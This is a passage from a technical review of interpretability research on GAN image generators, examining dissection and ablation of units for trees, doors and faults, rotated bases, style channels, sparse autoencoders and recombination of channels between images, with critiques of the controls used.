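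The improvement was measured on pictures selected for high activity in the fault units. Bau and colleagues write that their simple change to the network beats state-of-the-art GANs, but their FID of 27.14 can't be compared with a generator's usual FID, which is computed on random pictures. The gain should be smaller for random pictures, in which the fault units may be hardly active.

*On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the same work, describes an experiment in almost the same words but gives different numbers. The FID falls from 52.87 to 32.11, compared with 52.27 when random units are switched off, and the preference is 79.0%. The paper does not explain the difference. The 39% reduction in FID is close to the 37% in the other account.

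Researchers can also select the units automatically. For each unit, Bau and colleagues generated 200,000 pictures, kept the 10,000 in which the unit was most active, and calculated the FID of that subset. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were among the 20 that people had flagged.

In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) independently tested this automatic version on more generators, with less favourable results. They sorted the output of three Progressive GANs by hand and collected 1,000 faulty pictures from each. They labelled about 17% of the churches, 39% of the faces and 41% of the bedrooms as faulty. The discriminator's scores did not separate faulty pictures from normal ones, which may help explain why training did not remove the faults.

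They developed another way to find the units. They trained a classifier to tell faulty pictures from normal ones, used a heat map of the regions that drove its decisions as a mask for the fault, and ranked units by their IoU with that mask. The table gives the FID of the 1,000 faulty pictures after each treatment. The samples are too small to compare these values with the ones above.

| Treatment | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
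|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Ablate random units | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Ablate units chosen by FID | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Ablate units chosen by the classifier's masks | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Weaken such units in the first six layers, one layer after another | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| For comparison: 1,000 pictures labelled normal | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

Choosing which units to ablate by their FID helped with churches and bedrooms but made faces worse. One reason may be that a high FID can indicate unusual images as well as faulty ones. In layer 6 of the church generator, the unit with the fifth-worst FID was most active in natural-looking pictures. Ablating random units did harm in Tousi and colleagues' experiments, though it had been harmless in Bau and colleagues'. Tousi and colleagues ablated 20% of the units, or about 100 in a layer of 512, so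 they probably made a much larger change.

They also found that several units share each kind of fault. For one texture fault, neither automatic ranking put all the units involved in its top 20, and the fault remained after ablation. Ablating 15 units they had picked by hand removed it. Just ablating more units did not solve the problem. In one picture, it shrank a stain in the corner but also made the trees and the church worse.

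The fault experiments are relevant to composition, even though a stain is not an object, because they show that a small, well-chosen set of units can control one visible feature while a random set of the same size has no measurable effect. The 53.3% for trees would be easier to interpret with a comparable figure for 20 random units.

### Doors on walls, but not in the sky

Inserting an object tests a stronger claim than removing one. If the generator composes a scene from parts, forcing the door units on should add a door, and the later layers should fit it into its surroundings.

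The experiments use layer 4 of the church generator, where one position on the 8×8 grid corresponds to 32×32 pixels, about the right size for a door. Bau and colleagues set 20 door units to their k values at a single position. When the position was on a building, a door often appeared, and its orientation, size, material and style suited the building. If there was already a door there, it could become larger. The units were set to the same values each time, so the differences in style must have come from the rest of the layer.

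Bau and colleagues ran a more systematic version of the experiment in 2020. For each of 10,000 random pictures, they activated the 20 door units at each of the 64 positions in turn and used the segmenter to count the new door pixels. Doors were easy to add to buildings, especially on top of an existing window, but nearly impossible to add to a tree or the sky. The researchers also built a drawing tool in which a user brushes a concept such as "dome" onto a church and the program activates 20 dome units under the brush. In their example, a dome replaced a steeple.

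Windows make the best sites, which fits a pattern across these experiments. Switching off the window units turned windows in the DCGAN bedrooms into doors and mirrors, and sometimes turned windows in Progressive GAN into paintings. The generators may represent doors, windows, mirrors and pictures in mostly the same way, with a smaller number of units determining which one appears.

To find out where in the network doors inserted into the sky are lost, Bau and colleagues measured how much each unit's feature map changed in every later layer. They divided each change by the unit's average magnitude, then took the mean over the layer. A small change in layer 4 grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. In layer 14, the change was larger for insertions near a building than for those near trees or sky.

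Bau and colleagues say that later layers can "veto" a door. The word suggests a mechanism that recognises a misplaced door and cancels it, which is more than the measurements show. Later layers may instead draw a door only when door units and wall units are active together, in which case no door would appear in the sky even without such a mechanism. The intervention sets only 20 units at one position. The other 492 units there still have their values for sky, as do all the units at neighbouring positions, which the next layer's 3×3 filters also take as input. To test this explanation, one could force the wall units on as well, or insert the door units over a larger area. Bau and colleagues list why a door can't appear in the sky among the questions their method does not answer.

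The choice of units may also contribute. The 2018 experiment selected units by their effect at positions where a door was already present or possible. In church pictures these positions are mostly on buildings, so the experiment did not search for units that could put a door in the sky. The 2020 experiment found the same pattern without selecting units by insertion, but it used the units that best match existing doors, which are also on buildings.

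Whether the result counts for or against composition depends on what one expects composition to include. The evidence in favour is that the same instruction to add a door produces different doors on different buildings, which a stored patch of pixels could not do. However, a person who can compose scenes from parts can also draw a door in the sky, while the generator apparently has a variable for doors that works only in the kinds of scenes where the training photographs had them.

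### The walls behind the trees

When Bau and colleagues switched off tree units, walls and windows appeared where the trees had been, as if the trees had been hiding them. They argue in their 2020 paper that the generator seems to have computed more detail than the final picture needs, and that this "strongly suggests" a structured model of the scene that goes beyond the visible pixels.

If that is right, the generator represents a church as a whole building with a tree in front of it, much as a person would. But the pictures alone are not enough to show this, because the eleven layers after layer 4 run again after the ablation. With the tree signal gone and parts of a church on either side, those layers may fill the gap with more church because that is the most likely continuation. Image-editing programs can similarly fill a hole in a photograph with a wall that the photograph never contained.

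Under both accounts, layer 4 contains only numbers on an 8×8 grid, which later layers turn into a wall. The accounts differ on where the information that determines the new wall is. If the generator had computed the hidden wall, that information should be in the non-tree units at the positions the tree covered. If the later layers fill the gap, it should be in the positions around the tree.

An experiment could test whether a window revealed by ablating a tree's units is determined by the surroundings or by the other units at the tree's positions. Researchers would replace the values of those other units with values from another church picture that has a tree in the same place, leave the surroundings alone, and repeat the ablation. If the same window appears, the surroundings determined it; if a different window or none appears, the original values under the tree did. The test would need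 many pictures to average out cases where the replacement values clash with their new neighbours.

One could also ablate the units that match trees in successively later layers (5, 6, 7 and so on), leaving fewer layers to fill the gap. If walls hidden by the trees still appeared in detail when only a few layers remained, that would favour the account of Bau and colleagues.

The answer may well be a mixture. A generator could encode something as coarse as "the wall continues here" under the tree, and its later layers could add the windows.

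### Values the network does not normally produce

Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, develop the objection that forced values can put a generator into a state it never reaches by itself. They call an intervention faithful if the original generator could have produced the resulting picture from some latent code. Unfaithful interventions may cause artefacts, for example when a large forced value drives later units to their limits.

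Besserve and colleagues call a set of units modular, and so safe to change, if every combination of values it can take is compatible with every combination the rest of the layer can take. Forcing each unit to a value that is normal on its own is not enough. All units in a GAN depend on the same z, so their values are related, and a typical door value may never occur alongside typical sky values. By this standard, the door units are probably not modular. Besserve and colleagues recommend copying the chosen units' values from another generated picture, which at least keeps those values consistent with one another.

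Researchers who study language models have also debated whether to switch units off by setting them to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and not necessarily a neutral one. In Progressive GAN, units can also go below zero, because the network shrinks negative values without removing them. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) prefers resample ablation, which substitutes the value from a different input, since every such value occurs naturally. Others commonly substitute the average. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that both methods remove the information that varies between inputs and keep what is constant. For tree units, an average over all church pictures would include many trees, so it would make more sense to take the replacement from positions without a tree.

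Bau and colleagues' experiments partly address the concern that setting units by hand disrupts the generator. To insert an object, in 2018 they set each unit to its average over real occurrences of that object, and in 2020 they set it to a level it exceeds 1% of the time, so no single unit went far outside its usual range. Ablating 20 random units also hardly changed the FID, which suggests that zeroing units does not in itself make the pictures worse.

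The random units are not a perfect control, however. Bau and colleagues chose test pictures in which the fault units were highly active, so zeroing those units changed the layer a lot, while zeroing 20 random ones may have changed it very little. This hardly matters for the fault experiment, because zeroing the fault units improved the pictures, and a larger random disturbance would probably make them worse. It matters more for trees, since a large enough disturbance of any kind might break up a tree.

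A control from a recent study of image classifiers would also suit channel ablations in GANs. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) compares each ablation with the same change in values, but with the channels shuffled. The shuffled change has the same size and affects the same positions, but no longer corresponds to what the ablated part had computed. In the smallest MambaVision classifier, removing one block of layers did about the same damage as the shuffled change. Averaged over blocks, the difference in accuracy was between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. In another classifier, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change, which shows that the control can detect an effect of content.

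A control for the church experiment would be to record how much the ablation changes each of the 20 tree units at each position, apply those changes to 20 other units, and count the tree pixels again. If the loss of tree pixels is far below 53.3%, the effect is specific to the tree units. That seems likely because the buildings stayed intact, but the size of the difference can't be determined from the pictures.

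### Other units that draw the same object

The simplest explanation for the remaining 46.7% of the tree pixels is that other units in layer 4 also help to draw trees, as Bau and colleagues suggest for windows.

Redundancy makes a failed ablation hard to interpret. If an object survives, the ablated units may not help draw it, or other units may be able to draw it without them. Testing units one at a time can therefore underestimate the effect of all of them. In an extreme case, Kousar and Zia found that removing all blocks of one type from their classifiers lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. Bau and colleagues reduce this problem by ablating units in sets, and in 2018 by choosing the set jointly, but a set of 20 is still small compared with 65 sofa units.

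*The Hydra Effect* and other studies of language models describe active compensation, or "self-repair", in which the rest of the network seems to adjust when a part is missing. In a GAN generator, later layers can react to the ablation, but the other units of layer 4 cannot, because their values depend only on earlier layers. Because Progressive GAN rescales the values at each position, removing a strong tree signal strengthens whatever remains there in the next layer. This could account for some of the surviving trees.

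Even the language-model version may involve less adjusting than it seems. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four language models that judge whether statements are true. They changed a component's signal by degrees, rather than switching it fully off, and measured how much other components then contributed to the answer. Of 81 of these other components, 68 responded reliably, and within the normal range their response was roughly linear. In 52 of these, the contribution moved in the opposite direction to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that such a component already opposes the signal in the undisturbed network, and that ablation releases this opposition rather than causing a new adjustment. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the effect in the cases they checked.

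No one has shown that GAN generators have counterweights, but the graded method would be easy to apply to them. Bau and colleagues already use partial ablation in the optimisation that chooses units. Researchers could also use it for measurement, by reducing the tree units to 75%, 50% and 25% of their values and counting the trees each time. If the trees shrank steadily, that would suggest many small contributions adding up, whereas trees that stayed whole and then vanished would suggest a threshold in the later layers, as one would expect if the generator either draws a tree or leaves it out.

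### One segmenter for selection and scoring

The tree and door experiments use the same segmenter to identify tree units and to count the tree pixels left after those units are removed. A wrongly identified unit can therefore pass the removal test. If the segmenter labels dense green texture as "tree", units for green texture will have a high IoU with trees, and ablating them will remove green texture and so lower the tree pixel count. Testing on new pictures doesn't help, because the segmenter will mislabel green texture there too.

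The 2018 optimisation adds a risk because it searches directly for changes that alter the segmenter's output. Weaknesses in the segmenter can lead it to changes that affect the labels more than they affect what a person would see. The risk is smaller because the search adjusts only 512 values and must use the same values across many pictures, so it cannot tailor them to each one.

Ablation may also create pictures that the segmenter handles badly. Half a tree with a smeared edge might get no label, though a person would still call it a tree, and the 53.3% figure would then be too high. Bau and colleagues' main safeguard for the intervention results is to show pictures, in which the trees, people and curtains visibly disappear.

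The experiment on faults mostly avoids the circularity, because people chose the units, while FID and a separate group of people judged the result. The automatic version is circular because it uses FID both to choose the units and to score them. For trees and doors, a second segmenter trained on different photographs could do the scoring. Alternatively, people could outline the trees in a few hundred pairs of pictures, made with the tree units on and off, without being told which is which.

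## Whether concepts sit in single channels or in directions

Dissection and ablation both treat the unit as the thing to label or switch off, but there are other ways to divide up a layer. At each position, layer 4 of the church generator has 512 values, which together specify a point in a 512-dimensional space. The units are one set of axes for that space. Rotating the axes produces 512 new coordinates, each a weighted sum of the units. If Q is the rotation, r the original values and f the rest of the generator, then

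$$f'(Qr) = f(Q^{\top}Qr) = f(r)$$

where f′ is a version of f that first undoes the rotation. It draws exactly the same pictures, and the next convolution can build the undoing into its weights. The pictures therefore can't show whether "tree" belongs to one unit or to a direction that runs diagonally across many.

### A tree that neither unit matches

Suppose a layer has two units, with values a and b, and trees cover 20 of its 100 positions. The sum a + b represents trees and is 4 at a tree and 0 elsewhere. The difference a − b represents lighting and has five levels, each found at a fifth of the tree positions and a fifth of the others.

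| Lighting | a and b at a tree | a and b elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Very dark | −2 and 6 | −4 and 4 |
| Dark | 0 and 4 | −2 and 2 |
| Medium | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Bright | 4 and 0 | 2 and −2 |
| Very bright | 6 and −2 | 4 and −4 |

The direction a + b matches trees perfectly, with an IoU of 1. Unit a exceeds 5 only at the four very bright trees, which gives an IoU of 4/20 = 0.2, the same as marking the whole picture. Lower thresholds include more trees but also bright positions without a tree, and none scores above 0.24. Unit b has the same problem, but with very dark trees.

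Both units would still pass the two tests that Bau and colleagues used in 2018, so dissection would yield two tree units even though the layer has one tree direction. Some of the 31 table units in the dining-room generator could share a direction in the same way.

Ablation would be misleading too. Where there is a tree in medium light, setting a to zero halves the tree signal and also darkens the spot. Setting both units to zero removes the tree but resets the lighting to medium. Subtracting the average of a and b from each unit removes the tree without changing the lighting.

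There is still some reason to expect single units to be special. Progressive GAN shrinks negative values in each unit separately, so it treats the directions of single units differently from directions that mix units. The rescaling that follows depends only on overall magnitude, so it favors no direction. StyleGAN also scales each unit separately. The random input z has no preferred axes. *GANSpace* (2020), which looks for useful directions in generators, points out that z has the same distribution in every direction, so its single coordinates are equivalent to random directions.

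### Rotating a classifier's units

In a 2017 paper on classifiers, Bau and colleagues tested whether single units are easier to interpret than random combinations of units. Earlier work had found that they are not. If that were generally true, rotating a layer's representation would change which concepts its coordinates match, but not how many.

Researchers trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, to recognise types of places, then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of its last convolutional layer. They checked which concepts each new coordinate matched and counted the distinct concepts. The count fell by 80%. With partial rotations, larger rotations reduced the count more.

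*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the work, repeats the rotation experiment ten times on each of two AlexNets and reports a drop in matches for both. It also tests whether a network can learn from the rotated values. Retraining the top layers raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotated values and to 51.9% with the original ones, so the rotation removed most of the matches but almost none of the usable information.

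This is good evidence that units match concepts better than random directions do, but weaker evidence that they match concepts better than every other direction. If "tree" were a particular combination of ten units, a random rotation of 256 units would almost never produce it. The 80% figure is also based on a count of concepts that pass an IoU cut-off of 0.04, so a moderate fall in many IoUs could produce a large fall in the count.

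A rotation would make a good control for GANs as well. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several common methods, including some causal analyses, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An untrained generator draws no trees to match, so it would be an awkward control for dissection. But a rotated generator draws the same trees as the original, and the segmenter makes the same mistakes on them. One could ablate the 20 rotated coordinates that best match trees and compare the loss of tree pixels with the 53.3% loss for ordinary units.

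### Single style channels in StyleGAN2

*StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) makes the most detailed case that concepts sit in single channels of a GAN. It examines StyleGAN2, a revised StyleGAN in which each channel has one style value that sets its strength. The version that generates 1024×1024-pixel faces has 9,088 style values, of which 6,048 act on feature maps and the rest act where the network converts feature maps to colours.

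Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and used 40 classifiers to score them for attributes such as grey hair and smiling. They kept the 31 attributes that were common enough, then trained small models to predict each one from z, from w or from the style values. Disentanglement measures how close each coordinate comes to capturing only one attribute, and completeness measures how close each attribute comes to depending on only one coordinate. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

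| Coordinates | Disentanglement | Completeness | Accuracy of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| w | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Style values | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| *Second set of pictures:* a different w for each layer | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| *Second set of pictures:* style values | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The style values outnumber the coordinates of w, 9,088 to 512, but that alone does not explain their higher scores. In the second set of pictures, each of 18 layers has its own w, which gives 9,216 coordinates, and this space still scores lower. Both measures, however, depend on the choice of axes. A space with an excellent direction for smiling would score low if that direction ran diagonally to the axes, so the table shows that style channels are good axes but not that w lacks good directions.

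To find channels with a local effect, Wu and colleagues calculated how strongly each pixel would respond to a small change in a channel's style value. They selected the most responsive pixels, matching the size of the region being tested (such as the bed), and measured how much they overlapped with that region. They divided the overlap by the square of the region's size so that large and small regions would have the same expected score by chance. A channel counted as local if the same kind of region scored highest in most of 1,000 pictures and the next most frequent top scorer came first no more than half as often.

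| Generator | Channels tested | Local channels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 | 30.9% |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 | 15.3% |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 | 7.8% |

In the bedroom generator, 27.6% of the local channels act on the bed. In all three generators, most local channels are in the middle layers, which is also where dissection found the most object units in Progressive GAN. The evidence is causal because it comes from measuring what each channel does to the image, but it does not show that the channels control whole objects. A channel that only changes the colour of the bedspread would also count as local to the bed. As with the dining tables, the high share for faces may be partly due to position, because the photographs show faces in nearly the same place.

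Wu and colleagues also looked for single channels that control a named attribute of faces. They found at least one for 16 of 26 attributes, but none for the others, including "young" and "chubby". For gender, grey hair and lipstick, they compared their channels with directions from two earlier methods. When each method changed the target attribute by the same amount, the single channels changed other attributes least. This is a fairer test than comparing channels with a random rotation, because researchers had deliberately looked for those directions. But each direction affects all the channels of one or more layers. Combinations of a few style channels might do better still, and Wu and colleagues leave those to future work.

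### Matching units in separately trained networks

If a network's axes were arbitrary, a unit in one network would rarely have a close counterpart in another trained separately. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looks for such counterparts in three GANs (BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and its larger successor StyleGAN-XL) and five recognition networks. Of the recognition networks, one was trained with class labels, one with captions, and three on images without labels.

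The method needs no segmenter. A GAN generates 1,600 images, and the recognition networks process them. For every pair of units, one from the GAN and one from a recognition network, the method calculates the correlation between their feature maps over all images and positions. It keeps a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches, and then keeps only the GAN units that have a partner in every recognition network. Grouping near-duplicates typically leaves about 50 shared concepts for a given set of images. For pictures of tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, these concepts include the fish, the person's head and hand, contours, shading and skin tone.

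The paper then uses the matches to reconstruct photographs. The method searches for a latent code that reproduces a given photograph, with an added term that rewards agreement between matched units. Across 5,000 ImageNet photographs, adding the term raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels. The matched units therefore carry information useful for drawing the picture.

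The shared units support the view that networks' axes are not arbitrary, but the count of about 50 shared concepts needs to be compared with a baseline. Every unit has five closest matches, however poor, so some mutual pairs would appear even between rotated networks. The count is also small for generators with thousands of units, and some of the shared units follow colours or edges, which would support the pixel-pattern account as much as the object account. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) has since matched neurons across language models with up to 14 billion parameters, and between a diffusion image generator and a recognition network.

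### Do selective units matter?

A unit can match a concept well and still contribute little to what the network does. In a classifier, researchers measure how selective a unit is with the formula

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{top}} - \bar{x}_{\text{rest}}}{\bar{x}_{\text{top}} + \bar{x}_{\text{rest}}}$$

where x̄<sub>top</sub> is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most, and x̄<sub>rest</sub> is its average on all other classes. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared selectivity with the effect of ablating the unit. In classifiers for ten kinds of small photographs, the more selective units tended to be less important, with a correlation of −0.428. Most of this came from the early layers, and in later layers there was no relation. The paper suggests that selectivity may even harm a network.

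Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They ablated a unit that responds to beds in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy barely moved, from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. More than half of the units in that layer, when ablated, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%. Ablating the five most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28% on average, while ablating random units made almost no difference.

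They also used the rotation to test causal effects, by rotating the layer, setting one of the new coordinates to zero and rotating back. Removing a random direction did less damage to any particular class than removing a unit did. So in AlexNet, units matched concepts better than random directions did, and removing them affected the output more.

This seems to settle the narrower dispute, since a selective unit can matter a lot for a few classes but hardly affect the average. The same is true in generators, where ablating the tree units left the church pictures looking about as realistic as before, so a measure of overall realism would have made those units seem unimportant.

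Redundancy among units still complicates tests that remove one unit at a time. In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) made an image that strongly activated a chosen unit, then counted how many other units in the layer were more active on it. In a small classifier, selective units had more such substitutes, especially in early layers, which could explain why removing one did little harm. This relation did not hold in a larger classifier trained on ImageNet. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that another group, which ablated many units together, found selectivity beneficial.

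Ablation also can't show whether a network needed selective units in the first place, because it removes a unit from a network that learned to rely on it. Researchers can instead discourage selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that this made classifiers more robust to natural image corruptions. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selective units matter for learning in the first epochs (passes through the training data). When Zhou and colleagues switched off a random half of the channels at each training step, the information about each class spread over more units and far fewer units matched a concept, but accuracy fell by only 2%. Whether concepts sit in single units therefore depends partly on how the network is trained, and a result for one GAN may not hold for another.

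### Does IoU pass the sanity checks?

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests whether 18 common scores distinguish a correct label for a neuron from a faulty one. The first check removes a random half of the marks that show where the concept is present, to imitate a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. The second doubles the number of marks by adding new ones at random, to imitate a label that is too broad. A score passes if it falls in both checks for more than 90% of neurons.

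IoU passed both checks. It fell for 93.6% of real neurons in the first and 99.8% in the second, and for all of the simulated neurons that matched their concept perfectly. Only four other scores passed, including ordinary correlation. In a further test on neurons whose concept was already known, correlation ranked correct labels above wrong ones more reliably than IoU (0.88 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect), probably because correlation uses the neuron's actual values.

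These checks used classifiers and language models, and the paper describes passing them as necessary but not sufficient. In the two-unit example, the label "tree" for unit a would pass both checks, because its IoU of 0.2 would fall to about 0.17 if half the marks were deleted and to 0.1 if there were twice as many. Finding the best label for a unit by IoU therefore doesn't show that the unit is the right thing to label.

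### Units with several roles, and sparse autoencoders

Anthropic (2023), an AI company, argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons would store them as overlapping directions.

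A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that tries to recover those directions. It approximates a layer's values x at one position as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where b is a constant, each d<sub>i</sub> is a learned direction and f<sub>i</sub>(x) is how strongly that direction is present. There are usually more directions than units, and training penalises using many of them at once. Unlike a random rotation, this searches for good directions, so it is a more serious competitor to single units.

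Gorton (2024), *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Researchers had already found units in the network that respond to curves at particular angles, but had found none for some of the angles in between. The autoencoders found directions for several of these missing angles. They also split a unit that responds to two very different curves into one direction for each curve, plus a third for both together. The third direction weakened as Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, which suggests that it was an artifact of the autoencoder. Gorton presents these results as examples and makes no claim about how common they are.

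Little or no published work seems to train sparse autoencoders on the feature maps of a GAN generator. The closest work is probably *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* (2024). It runs a chain of up to 4,096 points through StyleGAN2's space of w vectors, for faces, animals and cars, and treats the line from each point to the next as a candidate direction. People then judge from the images which directions have a clear meaning. The method finds directions in the latent code, so it cannot show how a middle layer represents an object such as a tree.

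### The return to neurons in 2026

Research on language models has recently moved back towards single neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, and about 7% have two related jobs. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's values. Cammarata stresses that these figures depend on where one draws the line between one job and two.

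The essay also attributes most of the apparent mixtures in InceptionV1 to design faults in the network and weak research tools. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports Cammarata's explanation that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. It also reports the view of Chris Potts of Stanford University that the essay is little more than a hunch.

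Studies of language models offer firmer measurements. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the directions from sparse autoencoders. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations and raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, though they also found neurons with several unrelated roles. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models with the same limit on the error. Larger models needed more neurons for each word or word fragment, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

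In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron has two roles when judged by its inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" for both.

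This evidence comes from language models and a classifier, so it is limited evidence of how often a GAN unit has one role. The methods are easier to apply to GANs. For instance, the living-room unit that is active on both sofas and ceilings might add the same thing to both, such as a broad pale surface. Ablating the unit separately at sofas and at ceilings could help researchers test this. Cammarata's separate count for negative values is also relevant to Progressive GAN, whose units can have negative values. Dissection labels a unit only by where its values are high, so it would miss anything the unit adds to the image when its values are strongly negative.

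## Recombining parts of different images

Recombination is a stricter test of composition than removal, because damaging a layer can also make an object disappear. A researcher copies the internal values that supposedly produce the hair in one portrait into another, then runs the remaining layers. If the generator builds pictures from parts, the new hair should appear and fit the head, and the face should stay the same. The door insertions described earlier were a partial version of this test, but they set a few units to the same fixed values each time rather than copying values from another image.

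### Transplanting a group of channels

Besserve and colleagues generate two pictures from latent codes z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> and save the values of one middle layer for each. They combine a set of channels E from the second picture with all the other channels from the first, then run the later layers on the mixture to produce what they call a hybrid. The generator is frozen and they train nothing else for this step, so they supply only the choice of E.

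To choose E, they measure where in the picture each channel has an effect. The influence map of a set of channels is

$$\mathrm{IM}(E) = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2}\,\big|\,Y_{E \leftarrow z_2}(z_1) - Y(z_1)\,\big|$$

where Y(z<sub>1</sub>) is the original picture and Y<sub>E←z₂</sub>(z<sub>1</sub>) is the hybrid. At each pixel, the map gives the average size of the change over many random pairs. The absolute value prevents a brightening in one pair from cancelling a darkening in another.

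Besserve and colleagues compute this map for each channel, smooth it and keep only the strongest quarter of its pixels. They stack the black-and-white maps into a matrix S, with one row per channel, and approximate S as the product WH, where W and H have no negative entries. The rows of H are a few template patterns, and W gives the weight of each template in each channel's map. They assign each channel to the group whose template has the largest weight, and they choose the number of groups by hand.

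The researchers examined the stability of the groupings most closely in a variational autoencoder, a different kind of generator, trained with an encoder to reproduce its training pictures. With three groups, its channels divided into background, face and hair. Two runs of the grouping on partly different sets of channels agreed on more than 90% of the channels they shared, but agreement fell considerably with four groups. In a DCGAN trained on the same celebrity photographs, three groups again seemed best, but they matched familiar concepts less well. One group combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head, though the DCGAN's hybrids still looked good.

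The method groups channels only by where they act in the picture, so the groups could reflect position rather than objects, as could Wu and colleagues' local face channels. A "hair" group, for example, may control whatever appears at the upper edge of the picture. Besserve and colleagues prove that their method finds the right groups in a toy model, but only if each module influences some area of the picture that no other module does. In pictures of churches, where trees can stand almost anywhere, the influence map of a tree channel would spread over most of the picture. The face results are therefore at least as much evidence for separable regions as for separable objects.

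Besserve and colleagues found it harder to hybridise images in two larger GANs, BigGAN and BEGAN, which generates faces. Transplants worked better in both when they replaced channels in two successive layers. They suspect this is because BEGAN has more layers. Both networks also have connections that skip some layers, so information about the original image may bypass the replaced channels, in which case the module includes more than the channels of one layer.

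BigGAN hybrids can combine different classes. Some mixtures of a cockerel and an ostrich changed the background but left the bird very similar. Mixing a koala with a teddy bear produced a teddy bear in a tree, and also an animal with a teddy's texture and a koala's colour against a plain indoor background. The teddy bear in a tree separates an object from its setting, as composition requires, but the other hybrid separates texture from colour, which a generator could do without any variable for an object.

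For BEGAN, the Fréchet inception distance between hybrids and real photographs was 2%, 14% or 16% higher than that of ordinary generated faces, depending on the group. This suggests that the transplants do little damage, but a transplant that changed nothing would score best. The group with the 2% increase also produced the hybrids closest to ordinary generated faces.

Longer training may make layers less separable. In *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models*, Besserve, Sun and colleagues (2020) stretched all the feature maps of one layer sideways by half in a variational autoencoder trained on faces. Stretching a fine layer caused slight artefacts after 10,000 training steps and worse ones after another 40,000. They argue that two neighbouring layers can split the computation in many ways that produce the same images, and that training drifts towards splits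 that distort the image more when only one layer is changed. Adding a training term to counteract this drift kept the distortions smaller.

### Transferring a bed's appearance

Bedrooms are a better test than faces because the position of the furniture varies from picture to picture. Collins, Bala and colleagues (2020), in *Editing in Style*, transferred the look of a bed, a pillow or a window between two StyleGAN pictures using only the frozen generator. They clustered the vectors of values at every position of a 32×32 layer, and many clusters coincided with objects such as beds and windows. A person then named the clusters after looking at five to ten pictures.

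For each channel, Collins and colleagues calculated how much of its activity falls within the bed cluster. They then mixed the style scales of the two pictures:

$$s_{\text{new}} = s_{\text{target}} + q\,(s_{\text{reference}} - s_{\text{target}})$$

Each channel has its own q between 0 and 1. The method sets q to 1 for one channel after another, starting with those most specific to beds, until their estimated effect on the rest of the picture reaches a set limit. A style scale acts on a whole feature map, so the change stays within the bed only if the channels are specific to beds. The method transfers the bed's appearance but not its position, and it also works when the two rooms are seen from very different angles.

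Edits mostly affected only the part being edited. Across 50,000 edited faces, changes to the eyes and mouth were very local, while changes to the nose also slightly altered other parts of the face. In one bedroom image, editing the bed also altered a picture on the wall. The method did not always copy windows faithfully.

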